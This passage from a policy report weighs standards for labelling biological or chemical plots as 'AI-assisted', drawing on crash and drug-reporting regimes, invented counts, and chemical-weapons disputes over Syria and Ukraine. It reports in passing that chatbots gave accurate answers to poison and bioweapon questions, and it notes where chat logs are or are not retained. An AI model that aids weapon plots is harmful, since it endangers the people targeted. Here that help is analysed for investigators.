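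Evidence about the particular attacker can outweigh the average. Suppose an investigator starts with a 29% probability that the attacker needed AI, or odds of 0.4 to 1, and then finds that he had failed twice before he asked the chatbot. If that pattern is four times as likely among people who needed AI as among those who did not, the odds rise to 1.6 to 1 and the probability to 62%. The factor of four would be a judgement, and experts from two countries might well choose different numbers.

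This partly answers Wright and Puppe's objection that a group rate cannot prove what happened in one case. Investigators should start from the rate, then raise or lower their estimate based on evidence about the attacker. Without such evidence, they have only the average, and they should not present it as a finding about this attacker.

### Why plan scores do not fit the formula

The formula for probability of causation requires the share of people who succeeded, so it doesn't work with the much larger ratios from written tests. Anthropic's plan scores of 63% and 25% would give a probability of 60%, but a score of 63% does not mean that 63% of the plans would have worked.

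Suppose everyone without AI scored 25 and everyone with it scored 63. If a plan needs 60 points to work in practice, every success depends on AI. If it needs 90, nobody succeeds. The ratio of the scores is the same in both cases.

The ratio also depends on how the graders set the scale. If they gave every plan 20 extra points for being legible, the averages would become 83 and 45, and the formula would give 46% instead of 60%, even though the AI and the plans were the same.

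The figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is a little different because it is based on accuracy, the rate of correct answers. The formula turns it into 76%, which is roughly the chance that a novice's correct answer depended on AI. This is not the chance that an attack depended on AI, because the attacker would still have to carry out the work, and that was where most people in the laboratory trial failed.

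### Uncertainty can reverse the verdict

Governments must also decide what to do when the estimate is uncertain. Under a law that the United States Congress passed in 2000 to compensate people who had worked in the country's nuclear weapons programme, a worker with cancer generally qualifies if radiation at work was "at least as likely as not" the cause. Officials calculate a range for the probability of causation and use its upper 99% credibility limit, the value they are 99% sure the true figure does not exceed. The worker qualifies if that limit is 50% or more, so someone whose best estimate is only 20% can receive compensation if the estimate is uncertain enough.

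Applying the radiation rule to the laboratory trial reverses the result. The best estimate is 29%, well below 50%, so AI would not count as the probable cause. Under the radiation rule, AI would count, because the 99% limit must be higher than the 62% at the top of the published interval. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 99% limit is a ratio of about 2.9, which gives a probability of about 66%.

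A government that wanted to be nearly certain before calling an event AI-assisted would look at the other end of the range, where the probability is zero.

The radiation rule gives sick workers the benefit of the doubt, which is fair when their employer exposed them to the danger and may have kept poor records of it, but an incident label has no such claimant. The rule would also make the label easier to apply when the evidence is worse, because a smaller trial has a wider range and so a higher upper limit. With only ten participants, as at Los Alamos, almost any tool that didn't clearly hinder them would pass. It is more sensible to base the label on the best estimate and record the range beside it.

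### Each standard catches events that the other misses

An event can meet the substantial-uplift standard but fail the but-for standard, or the reverse. Uplift is how much AI improves the chances of people like the attacker, while the but-for standard depends on whether this particular event would have happened without AI.

Suppose a chatbot raises trained chemists' chance of success from 50% to 55%. Hardly anyone would call that ratio of 1.1 substantial, and most chemists who succeed would have done so without the chatbot. But one of them is about to give up because of a rare fault that no textbook or search result explains, and the chatbot identifies it. His messages show that he had asked everyone he knew and had no other way forward. His attack would not have happened without AI, so it meets the but-for standard, even though the average uplift for trained chemists is small.

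Suppose a chatbot raises a beginner's chance of success from 30% with textbooks and search to 90%. Tripling the chance is substantial on almost any definition. Of every 1,000 beginners, 900 would succeed with the chatbot, and 300 of those would have succeeded without it, assuming the chatbot never causes an attempt to fail. If a beginner's phone shows that a handler had already sent him working answers to every question he later put to the chatbot, his attack would probably have happened anyway. The attack meets the substantial-uplift standard but fails the but-for standard. The same would be true of the ricin plot if Saiyed's chatbot told him far more than textbooks and search could, and his handler's instructions would have taken him just as far.

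## How many reports would each standard produce?

Nobody has counted AI-assisted biological or chemical events under any standard. The nearest figure is ICCT's count of at least eleven plots involving generative AI, about six a year, which includes plots with any type of weapon. Any estimate of how many reports each standard would produce must therefore rely on reporting systems in other fields and arithmetic.

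### Alarming conversations are not events

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported a much larger number. It said "hundreds" of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, starting in summer 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate.

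OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities. The company says it reports conversations to the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. US law does not generally require it to report them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

A question alone is not an attack, a plot or a release, so this does not mean there were hundreds of events. Pearl reads the Journal's report as strongly implying that these were ordinary users, not safety testers, but an ordinary user may ask out of curiosity. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, one user who asked about ricin also said something about killing their parents. Only an investigation could have shown whether that was a plot, a fantasy or a joke.

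Suppose 300 users asked such questions and three of them intended to poison someone. Counting every conversation as a plot would overstate the number of plots a hundredfold, but if the company told nobody, the police might miss all three. The number of known events therefore depends partly on how often companies contact the police. OpenAI typically did so in 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. The figure is uncertain because Inshorts is a news aggregator summarizing an earlier Journal report. It also does not appear to be limited to cases involving poisons and pathogens.

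Conversations are also a poor unit to count because users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. One person who tries four chatbots could appear in four companies' records. Mediafax adds that it was unclear whether the users questioning those three chatbots were trying to make weapons or only testing what the chatbots could do. The OECD's monitor undercounts instead, because it files the whole story as a single incident.

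### Crashes with driver assistance in use

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has applied something close to an any-use standard since 2021. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The rule covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving. A company does not have to work out whether the system caused the crash, and must report even if it disputes the information it has received.

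NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a driving automation system as "engaged" even if the system rejected the driver's attempt to switch it on. An equally broad standard for AI-assisted events would count a request to a chatbot as AI use even if the chatbot refused it.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) estimates that companies will send 3,704 initial reports of driver-assistance crashes a year, which the agency calls a high-end figure. The agency also expects 5,425 about automated driving systems, and updates bring the total to 9,574. It assumes an analyst needs 15 minutes each for three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours each for the rest. That comes to about 6,600 hours a year, or full-time work for three or four people.

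So a regulator can handle thousands of reports without a causal test, but NHTSA limits the number in other ways. A driver-assistance crash is reportable only if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The 30-second window excludes earlier use of the system. AI use in a plot has no obvious time limit, so under a broad standard a question someone asked a chatbot a year earlier could count.

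NHTSA amended the rule in 2025, with effect from June 16, and kept the 30-second test. It made these changes to reduce the burden:

- Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA had often taken several days to follow up anyway.
- They no longer file monthly reports saying that nothing happened.
- Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. NHTSA found that duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion.
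- Minor crashes involving automated driving systems are reportable only if they cause more than $1,000 of damage or meet certain other conditions.

NHTSA now estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Part of the drop comes from better estimates and more experienced staff.

The reports are still hard to compare. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. The agency does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles travel, so a high count may only mean that a company has many cars on the road. Some companies have also confused the two kinds of system in their reports.

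Data from AI companies would probably be similarly uneven. A company that keeps its users' chats could appear in many more reports than the developer of an open-weight model, even if plotters used their models equally. If a government ranked AI products by the number of reports, the ranking would partly reflect how companies keep records.

### Drug reactions with a suspected cause

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to use a causal test to reduce the number of reports that added nothing meaningful to what it knew about a drug's safety (FDA, 2010). A company that sponsors a drug trial must send the agency an expedited report within 15 days, or 7 if the patient died, when a patient has a reaction that is serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug. In 2010 the agency revised the rule to make clear that sponsors should send these reports only if there was a reasonable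 possibility that the drug caused the reaction.

The FDA's office for cancer and blood drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number per drug application seems to have risen slightly after the new rule. FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them, or 14%, to be informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 20%.

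More than half of the audited reports described side effects that the drug's documents already listed, according to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*. Only 38 reports met all three criteria. Of those, 16 concerned "anticipated" events, which such patients often have without the drug, leaving 22 reports.

The officials who did the audit said sponsors kept sending too many reports because countries' rules differed, thresholds were unclear and sponsors feared legal liability. WCG, which sells reporting software, published an interview on the subject, *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022). In it, the interviewer described the industry's attitude as "Better to send than not send", and Robert Temple of the FDA also blamed anxiety about leaving something out and a lack of safety experts at small companies.

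*Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier interviews and surveys which found that the rule did little or nothing to reduce the work, largely because sponsors feared the consequences of misjudging the cause. In the paper's own focus groups, 23 staff at British trial units described a similar conflict between efficiency and caution.

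The audit is now old, and the FDA replaced its guidance in December 2025, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, so the informative share may have changed. But the episode still suggests that a stricter causal test would not automatically reduce the number of reports. If officials could be blamed for leaving out an event but not for adding a doubtful one, they might apply the but-for standard almost as loosely as the any-use standard.

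Drug companies can be penalised for not reporting, but governments may have an incentive to stay silent, because reporting a plot could embarrass them or reveal how they found out. Underreporting may therefore be the larger problem between states, and the crash and drug figures can't be used to estimate its extent.

The FDA prefers to solve this by looking at groups of patients, because one heart attack in a trial of older people is little evidence about the drug. Temple wants sponsors to compare the rate of heart attacks in patients who took the drug with the rate in those who did not, and to report the combined result if it suggests the drug is responsible. This can reveal a pattern that no individual report shows, but it requires good records of both groups.

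### Counting 200 invented events

Suppose the participating governments discover 200 biological or chemical events in a year. This number makes the arithmetic easy and is not a forecast. In the count that Alexe cites, ricin cases average only about one a year, but suspicious releases of all kinds would add many more.

In 120 of the 200 events (60%), someone responsible for the event used AI in some way. In 40 of those, they used it for a step specific to the weapon. AI gave substantial uplift in 12 events, and 6 would not have happened without it. Four events are in both groups, and all 14 events in either group involved weapon-specific use.

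Now suppose that AI adoption among the people responsible rises to 90%, and that the new users ask only for things they would otherwise have found just as easily in a book or through a search engine. AI's causal role has not changed. If a third of users still ask about the weapon, the counts become:

| Standard | Labels at 60% adoption | Labels at 90% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 120 | 180 |
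| Weapon-specific use | 40 | 60 |
| Substantial uplift | 12 | 12 |
| But-for | 6 | 6 |

When adoption rises from 60% to 90%, the any-use count rises by 50%, although AI is responsible for no more events than before. A newspaper could accurately report that AI-assisted events had increased by half, but most readers would wrongly conclude that AI was responsible for more events. The share of any-use events that depended on AI falls from one in 20 to one in 30, as expected from the base-rate argument. Limiting the label to weapon-specific use raises this share to one in 10, but the weapon-specific count still rises by half.

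The substantial-uplift count stays at 12 only because the new users learned nothing they couldn't have found in books or with search engines. Suppose instead that five of them got chatbot answers far better than any textbook, but also had handlers who sent them working instructions. The substantial-uplift count would rise to 17 under the general baseline, which leaves out handlers. The but-for count would stay at 6 because the five attacks would have happened without the chatbot.

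The opposite change, in which AI becomes more dangerous while adoption stays at 60%, is even more worrying. If AI makes six additional events possible, bringing the total to 206, the but-for count doubles from 6 to 12, while the any-use count rises only from 120 to 126. If any-use events occur independently at a steady average of 120 a year, the yearly count will typically differ from that average by about 11, so a government that watched only this count would probably miss the change. A but-for count of 12 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the average were still 6.

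### When half the records are missing

These counts assume that investigators know exactly what happened. Suppose now that half of the 200 events lack usable records, because someone wiped a phone, used a private model or took instructions from a handler whom the police never found. For simplicity, assume that the missing records are spread evenly over all kinds of event and that investigators judge the other 100 events correctly. At 90% adoption, the results are:

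| Standard | AI-assisted | Not AI-assisted | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Weapon-specific use | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Substantial uplift | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| But-for | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The missing records matter most under the stricter standards. The true total is between 90 and 190 under the any-use standard and between 3 and 103 under the but-for standard. The but-for total is therefore hard to estimate from the three confirmed cases without an assumption about the rest.

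Doubling the official count corrects for the unclassified events if they resemble the classified ones, in which case three listed cases correctly become six. But attackers who hide their tracks may be more likely to rely on AI than those who don't. Five of the six events that depended on AI might then be among those without records. The official list would contain one event, and doubling it would give two instead of six.

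How officials treat unclassified events can matter more than which standard they choose. Under the but-for standard, they would label 3 events if they left the unclassified ones unlabelled, but 103 if they labelled every event in which they couldn't rule out that AI was necessary. That is more than the 90 confirmed under the any-use standard. The drug rules contain a similar choice. Temple says the FDA wants evidence suggesting that the drug caused the reaction, and that this is not equivalent to the international guideline's phrase "reasonable possibility cannot be ruled out".

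Other evidence could help classify some of the unclassified events. Suppose police find that in 40 of them the attacker had working instructions from another source and would clearly have gone ahead without AI. Those events fail the but-for standard, even if nobody knows whether the attacker also used a chatbot, so the unclassified total under that standard falls to 60. This evidence would not settle whether the 40 events meet the any-use standard, because an attacker with instructions from another source could also have used a chatbot.

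But a complete chat log does not always show what the attacker would have done without the AI's answers. If investigators could not determine this for 10 of the 30 recorded events with weapon-specific use, the unclassified total under the but-for standard would rise again to 70.

### Too many alerts or too few

Even 180 reports a year is three or four a week. At NHTSA's average review time of about 41 minutes, one analyst could screen them all in roughly three weeks of full-time work. A report of a suspected poisoning would take longer to review than a crash report, but a national agency could still handle that many.

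The bigger danger is that people who receive the reports will stop taking them seriously. In the example, 29 out of every 30 events with the any-use label would have happened without AI. FDA officials complained even when about one report in seven was informative. Meredith Chuk, a medical officer in the agency's cancer office, said that the many uninformative reports made real safety signals much harder to detect, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*. Temple warned that a sponsor who reports everything could miss something important.

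A report can be informative even if the event could have happened without AI, because it might reveal a weakness in a model that a more capable attacker could exploit. The any-use list would therefore probably be more useful than the one-in-30 figure suggests, although nobody can say by how much.

Too few reports can hide patterns. Suppose plotters in five countries get the same dangerous answer from the same model, and each also has a handler. None of these events meets the but-for standard, so none of the five governments reports one as AI-assisted or learns about the other four. Under the any-use standard, all five would report, and an analyst could spot the pattern if the reports named the model and described its help. NHTSA uses crash reports this way to look for faults shared by particular vehicles or systems.

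Ortega argues for a wide definition because reporting systems for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens include near misses and early warning signs. Those systems deal with accidents, and an operator can often correct a fault before it causes another accident. But someone plotting an attack may change his methods once he knows what investigators look for. Still, a company can correct a weakness in its chatbot's safeguards whether or not the plot that exposed it would have succeeded.

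Overly cautious reporting rules are also hard to reverse. Thompson and colleagues trace some of today's drug-trial reporting burden to rules that followed a 2006 trial that seriously harmed six volunteers. They consider those rules necessary but say the changes also made reporting less efficient. After a serious AI-assisted attack, governments might likewise adopt a very broad reporting rule and struggle to narrow it later.

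Two probabilities determine whether governments will find more of the events that depended on AI under a broad or a narrow standard. Let *r* be the chance that the sending government recognises that an event depended on AI, and *f* the chance that the receiving government examines a report carefully enough to discover this. If the receivers examine every report on the short but-for list, they will find 6*r* of the six important events in the example. With the any-use list, they will find 6*f*. They will therefore find more under the any-use standard whenever *f* is greater than *r*.

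In the first weeks after an arrest, *r* is likely to be low, because investigators are still examining devices and may know little about what the attacker could have done without AI. If they recognise a third of the important events and the receivers properly examine half of all reports, the but-for list reveals two important events and the any-use list reveals three. But *f* depends on who receives the reports. Analysts with time to screen every message might keep *f* high, while senior officials who are woken at night for each of 180 events might soon examine fewer than a third.

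## Which standard gives states least to dispute?

A government that reads a report carefully may still reject it, and how easily it can do so depends on what the sender has to prove and who holds the evidence. The evidence on the ricin plot is probably spread over four countries. Indian police have the phones, and an American company may have chat logs. Saiyed earned his medical degree in China, so the records of his training are presumably there. Police say the handler is in Afghanistan, so anything he copied from a chatbot is probably there too.

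### The evidence and who holds it

| Standard | What someone must show | Who is likely to hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | Someone responsible used an AI system in connection with the event | Police, on seized devices; the company that runs the model |
| But-for | The event would not have happened without AI, given the suspect's training, contacts, other instructions and persistence | Police; universities and employers; the handler; sometimes an intelligence service |
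| Substantial uplift | The model helped much more than public sources would have helped someone with similar training | The company; researchers who run trials; government testers, who may classify their results |

The any-use standard needs the least evidence, and police often already have it. If the conversation is still on a seized phone, they may need the company only to confirm that it is genuine. If the suspect deleted it, they need the company's copy and have to ask quickly, because OpenAI usually erases a deleted chat after 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025). A court in a copyright case made OpenAI keep deleted chats for part of 2025, but that duty ended on September 26, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). If Saiyed deleted a chat on October 1, it would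 normally have been gone by October 31, a week before his arrest.

Police can ask the company to preserve a copy. OpenAI (2025) promises in its law-enforcement policy to do this for 90 days after a valid request, and for another 90 if the police ask again. If the police had made the first request on the day of Saiyed's arrest, the 180 days would have ended on May 6, 2026, the day after the NIA charged him, when officials were still analysing digital evidence. The policy relies on an American statute, so Indian police might have needed American authorities to make the request.

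Anthropic keeps some records much longer. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it keeps the chat for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven, for both consumers and business customers. An investigator who arrives in the third year might learn that a conversation looked dangerous but not what the chatbot said. They could use the score to help show that someone used AI, but not that the answers made any difference.

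According to The Decoder, some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no data, and the 2025 court order did not apply to them. A plotter who used an app built on such an account might leave no log with OpenAI. Anthropic appears to have closed this gap for its most capable models. In a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter shares what they say is the company's support page, which requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days.

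The but-for standard also needs evidence about what the suspect could have done without AI. Police can get some of this from his phone and from questioning him. The rest may be with a university, or with a foreign intelligence service that was listening to the handler and does not want to admit it.

To establish substantial uplift, an assessor needs the suspect's conversation with the model and an estimate of how much that model helps people like the suspect. Private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London. To prove uplift to another state, a government would have to share the conversation and the test results, or ask the other state to trust a summary.

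The conversation is hard to share safely if the chatbot gave real help towards a weapon, because the log contains that help and every government that receives it has another copy to protect. A log in which the chatbot only repeated a textbook is fairly safe to share, but it doesn't prove uplift. The test results are sensitive too, because they can reveal what the model does without its safeguards and which questions the testers considered important.

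### A model on a private computer

A plotter who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no log with any company. Police may find the model on his disk, but this shows only that he had it. If he wiped the conversations, they may be unable to prove that he used it, even if he relied on it at every step. He may also have retrained the model or downloaded an altered copy, in which case tests of the original release are poor evidence of the answers he got.

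An open-weight model is easier to test, though, than a commercial chatbot. A company can change or withdraw its chatbot, and then no outsider can test the version the plotter used. Police who recover an open-weight model have that exact version. If they also recover his questions, they can ask the model each one many times, since its answers vary. If he used a public release, experts in another country can repeat the test without confidential information from the developer. This would make it easier for them to agree on what the model could have told him, although it would be harder to establish whether he used it.

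### Who gains from the label

Suppose police break up a plot in one country and find that the suspect used a chatbot from another. The government where the event occurred might want to call it AI-assisted because the label shifts attention to a foreign company and away from the government's own failures, such as missing the handler for months. The label also gives it a reason to demand logs. But if the government mainly wants to blame a neighbour for sending the handler, the chatbot distracts from that accusation. The NIA's public statement on the ricin plot fits the second case, since it focuses on foreign handlers and leaves out AI, although weak evidence about the chatbot would explain the omission equally well.

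The government of the country where the model was developed will usually want to deny that the event was AI-assisted, to protect the company from foreign bans and itself from criticism. A government trying to pass stricter AI rules at home might welcome the label. If the model was developed in the country where the plot took place, the same government investigates the plot and protects the company, and people abroad may never learn that AI was involved.

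A rival of the developer's country gains from a label that names the company. The United States and China already make accusations of this kind. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, according to The Straits Times. China called the accusation groundless. Such copying could complicate even the question of who developed a model. If a plotter used a Chinese model that had learned from an American one, each government could say the dangerous knowledge came from the other's company.

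A rival of the country where the event occurred has different reasons to deny or claim the label. It may deny the label to keep attention on that country's police or, if its own citizens are accused of helping, to shift discussion from them to the chatbot's limits. It could equally claim the label to draw attention away from a handler on its own territory.

| Standard | Who gains most by claiming the label | Who gains most by denying it | Easiest way to deny it |
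|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | The developer's rival, which can name a company over a single question | The developer's state | Dispute that the record is genuine; calling the use trivial does not defeat the label |
| But-for | The state where the event occurred, if it wants the company to bear the blame | The developer's state | Point to a handler, a book or another chatbot that would have been enough |
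| Substantial uplift | The developer's rival, especially if it can test the model itself | The developer's state, which may have the best test results | Choose a higher baseline, or say that the people tested were unlike the attacker |

Under the any-use standard, the developer's state has little room to argue once police have a genuine log of the use. It will mainly object that the use was trivial, which is irrelevant under this standard. However, it can retaliate with the same charge, because when most plotters use some chatbot, each rival state will eventually find an event that involved the other's chatbot.

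Under the other two standards, the developer's state can nearly always describe a plausible history in which the plotter managed without AI, and the accusing state can describe one in which he gave up without it. Neither can prove its version, because nobody observed what would have happened without AI. This favours the side that wants no label, since a finding of "not shown" leaves the event unlabelled.

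Even experts with no stake in the result could disagree. Suppose two teams have a 90% chance of agreeing on each judgement they must make. Under the any-use standard, they have to make three:

- whether the system counts as AI
- whether the record is genuine
- whether the use was connected with the event

The but-for standard adds at least four more: how to describe the event, which AI to remove, whether the other sources would have been enough, and how long the suspect would have kept trying. Substantial uplift also adds four: the baseline, the comparison group, the size of the improvement and the size required. If the judgements are independent, the chance that the teams agree on all *n* of them is

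0.9^*n*

That is 73% for three judgements and 48% for seven. These figures are useful only for comparing the standards, because the 90% is invented and teams can disagree about one step but still reach the same verdict. By that comparison, the any-use standard gives states the fewest facts to dispute.

This calculation assumes good faith. Two international disputes about chemical and biological weapons suggest what happens without it.

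### Syria: one standard of proof, two governments

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans those weapons. When its inspectors investigated a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, they could say that someone had used chlorine but had no authority to say who. Member states gave the OPCW that authority later that year despite opposition from Syria and Russia, according to Al-Monitor (2023).

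The OPCW then set up a team to identify perpetrators. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team names those involved when a "sufficient and reliable body of information" gives it reasonable grounds to believe they were responsible. The team is not a court, and it can neither compel anyone to provide information nor make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty.

Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad rejected the team's findings, calling a 2021 report on the town of Saraqib "unfounded and fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. It also did not recognise the team's authority, Rudaw reports.

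Russia gave more detailed objections to the team's first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in Ltamenah in March 2017. The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020) attacks all three parts of the case:

- **Authority:** Western countries had forced the team on the OPCW, contrary to the treaty and its principle of consensus.
- **Evidence:** The investigators worked remotely and relied on anonymous witnesses. Groups hostile to the government had handed over samples months later in another country, so nobody could be sure where they came from.
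- **Standard:** The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the investigators could not reach an unequivocal conclusion.

The complaint that the investigation was done remotely is weaker than it looks, because Syria had repeatedly refused to cooperate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. Syria helped create the gap in the evidence that its ally Russia then cited. A state that develops AI models could likewise block access to chat logs and then dismiss the case for lack of them.

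Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new government gave the team access to the country and documents about an attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team used the same standard of proof as before. In January 2026, the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder there, injuring 35 named people. By October, the new government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme, according to the state news agency article *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

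Syria went from refusing entry to handing over its files while the standard stayed the same. This is good evidence that the wording of the standard had not kept Syria from cooperating. It does not prove that the findings were right, since the new government has its own reasons to expose the old one.

Russia's position changed much less. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, its UN ambassador argued that the new government's good relations with the OPCW did not make the team legitimate. He also doubted that anyone could now collect reliable evidence after years of fighting and air strikes. In October 2025, Russia's representative to the OPCW said that identifying perpetrators went beyond the treaty, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). A stricter standard of proof would not have answered that objection.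 It might have helped Assad's government, because investigators who cannot compel evidence would have found such a standard harder to meet.

### The 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Under Article V, states are expected to consult one another about problems, and under Article VI they can complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia used both articles to accuse Ukraine and the United States of prohibited work in Ukrainian laboratories.

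States met under Article V in September but did not agree on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022). Russia then proposed that the Security Council set up a commission of all 15 members to investigate. This would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered into alleged breaches of the Convention, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

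On November 2, Russia and China voted for the proposal; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, but even nine would not have been enough, because the three countries that voted against it are permanent members with a veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records the members' explanations, which mostly concern evidence. Ireland said Russia had presented nothing credible. The United States said that it and Ukraine had answered every allegation in September, but China said that some of Russia's questions were still unanswered and that an investigation was therefore reasonable.

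Other objections concerned the procedure. Mexico thought a commission could not realistically be ready to report by the resolution's 28-day deadline. Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022, in *SC*), called it "deeply problematic" that the country making the complaint had also written the resolution. She wanted the UN Secretary-General's separate mechanism for investigating alleged use of these weapons to stay independent of the Council's veto.

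The members also had no shared threshold for starting an investigation. Norway looked for "probable cause", Ghana for a "compelling prima facie case", and Mexico for evidence from the accuser. The United Arab Emirates abstained partly because the Council had no broad agreement on what should trigger Article VI. A threshold written beforehand could have removed this part of the disagreement, but it would not have supplied the missing evidence, and there is little reason to think it would have changed Russia's or America's vote.

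### What a better standard can change

In the Syria case, states mostly disputed the investigators' authority and, to a lesser extent, the evidence. Russia complained about the standard in only one sentence of a long document. In the Ukraine case, states disagreed mainly about whether the evidence justified any investigation, although the lack of a threshold made it harder to say how much evidence was enough. Neither case is evidence that better wording will persuade a government determined to reject a finding.

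A clear standard can still help other governments, which can check a claim against it even when the accuser and the accused will never agree. Ten of the Council's 15 members abstained in 2022, and several explained what would have persuaded them to go further. For an AI label, such governments could verify that a chat log exists far more easily than they could decide whether a plotter would have given up without AI.

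Both disputes also had higher stakes than a label would, because states were accused of breaking a treaty. A label would describe only how a plotter used a tool, so states would probably dispute it less, unless they took it as an accusation.

### Agreeing on the baseline beforehand

Governments could settle several judgements before any event occurs. For the substantial-uplift standard, they could agree on the baseline and the improvement required. In the illustration, this reduces the judgements left to make after an event from seven to five and raises the chance of full agreement from 48% to 59%. Agreeing on how to describe an event and which AI to remove has the same effect for the but-for standard. For the any-use standard, agreeing on a list of AI systems leaves two judgements and an 81% chance of full agreement.

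Chatham House recommends drafting such arrangements before a crisis, citing an American-led draft to phase down certain refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Drafting early has another advantage for the United States and China. Both develop leading models and could suffer an attack, so neither knows which side of a future dispute it will be on. Countries without AI companies know which side they will be on, and they may hold out for a looser test.

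Even with a fixed baseline, governments could still disagree about what this plotter would have done.

### Reviewing the evidence together

A joint panel of technical experts could examine the phone, confirm the log and test the model. Both governments will find it harder to call the panel illegitimate if they choose its members and accept its rules before an event. This consent may matter more than regional variety, which would not be enough to make the panel's findings acceptable. The OPCW team included staff from all five of the organisation's regional groups and used outside experts from three regions, but it still failed to satisfy Russia.

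Chatham House considers the most feasible option to be rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. But allies are the least likely to dispute an "AI-assisted" label. Britain and the EU sent a political signal when they jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024, but that is different from persuading Russia.

A panel that includes rivals needs a way to issue findings without unanimity, or either side can block every one. Its members could publish the facts they agree on and write separate opinions about what would have happened without AI. The agreed facts would often be enough to apply the any-use standard. For the other two standards, the separate opinions might only repeat the original dispute in more technical language.

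Time also limits investigations. The OPCW team spent about 21 months on Kafr Zeita and reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, but could not visit the town. A panel should be able to examine one phone much faster, but a new trial of how much a model helps beginners could easily take months.

### Sharing logs in confidence

Most disputes about use would be easier to settle if the company could show the log to both governments without publishing it. Under the any-use standard, the company might not need to show the conversation, only to confirm the account, the dates, whether the user asked about a weapon and whether the model answered or refused. To assess substantial uplift, the governments would need to see the model's answers, and copying those answers carries risks.

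The company could compute a cryptographic hash of the log when police first ask for it, to address the kind of objection that Russia raised about samples. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Both governments could keep the hash and later use it to check that nobody had altered the log since the request. The check would not show whether the company had originally saved the whole conversation.

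Governments could also agree that a state that withholds a log may not reject the label on the grounds that the log is missing. They would need an exception for logs the company had already deleted under its normal rules, though an early request to preserve the data would make such deletions less common.

The companies would have to take part, but The Straits Times noted in September that the US-China proposal lacked private-sector involvement. Triolo told VOA that the durability of a channel between the two governments would depend on how they protect sensitive information. One leaked log could end the sharing. Governments outside the arrangement also couldn't check confidential evidence, so they would have to trust the two states' account of it.

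### Leaving out the developer's name

The any-use standard's worst feature in a dispute is that an official finding can name a foreign company because someone asked its AI system one trivial question. Governments can avoid this by publishing only the kind of system, such as "commercial chatbot" or "open-weight model". A rival state then gains much less by calling the event AI-assisted, and the developer's state has less reason to deny it.

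The company still needs to know that its model was used, or it cannot fix a weakness in its safeguards. Analysts also need the model's name to spot patterns across countries. A confidential annex could give the name to the company and analysts, while the public label omits it. However, the public could not then see whether one company's products appear in far more events than another's, and the company would face less pressure to improve them.

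The AI system's name may become public anyway, as ChatGPT's did in the vendor's report on the Gujarat plot. A government that has not published a name can at least decline to confirm one until it has checked the log.

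## Can the duty to notify and the label use different tests?

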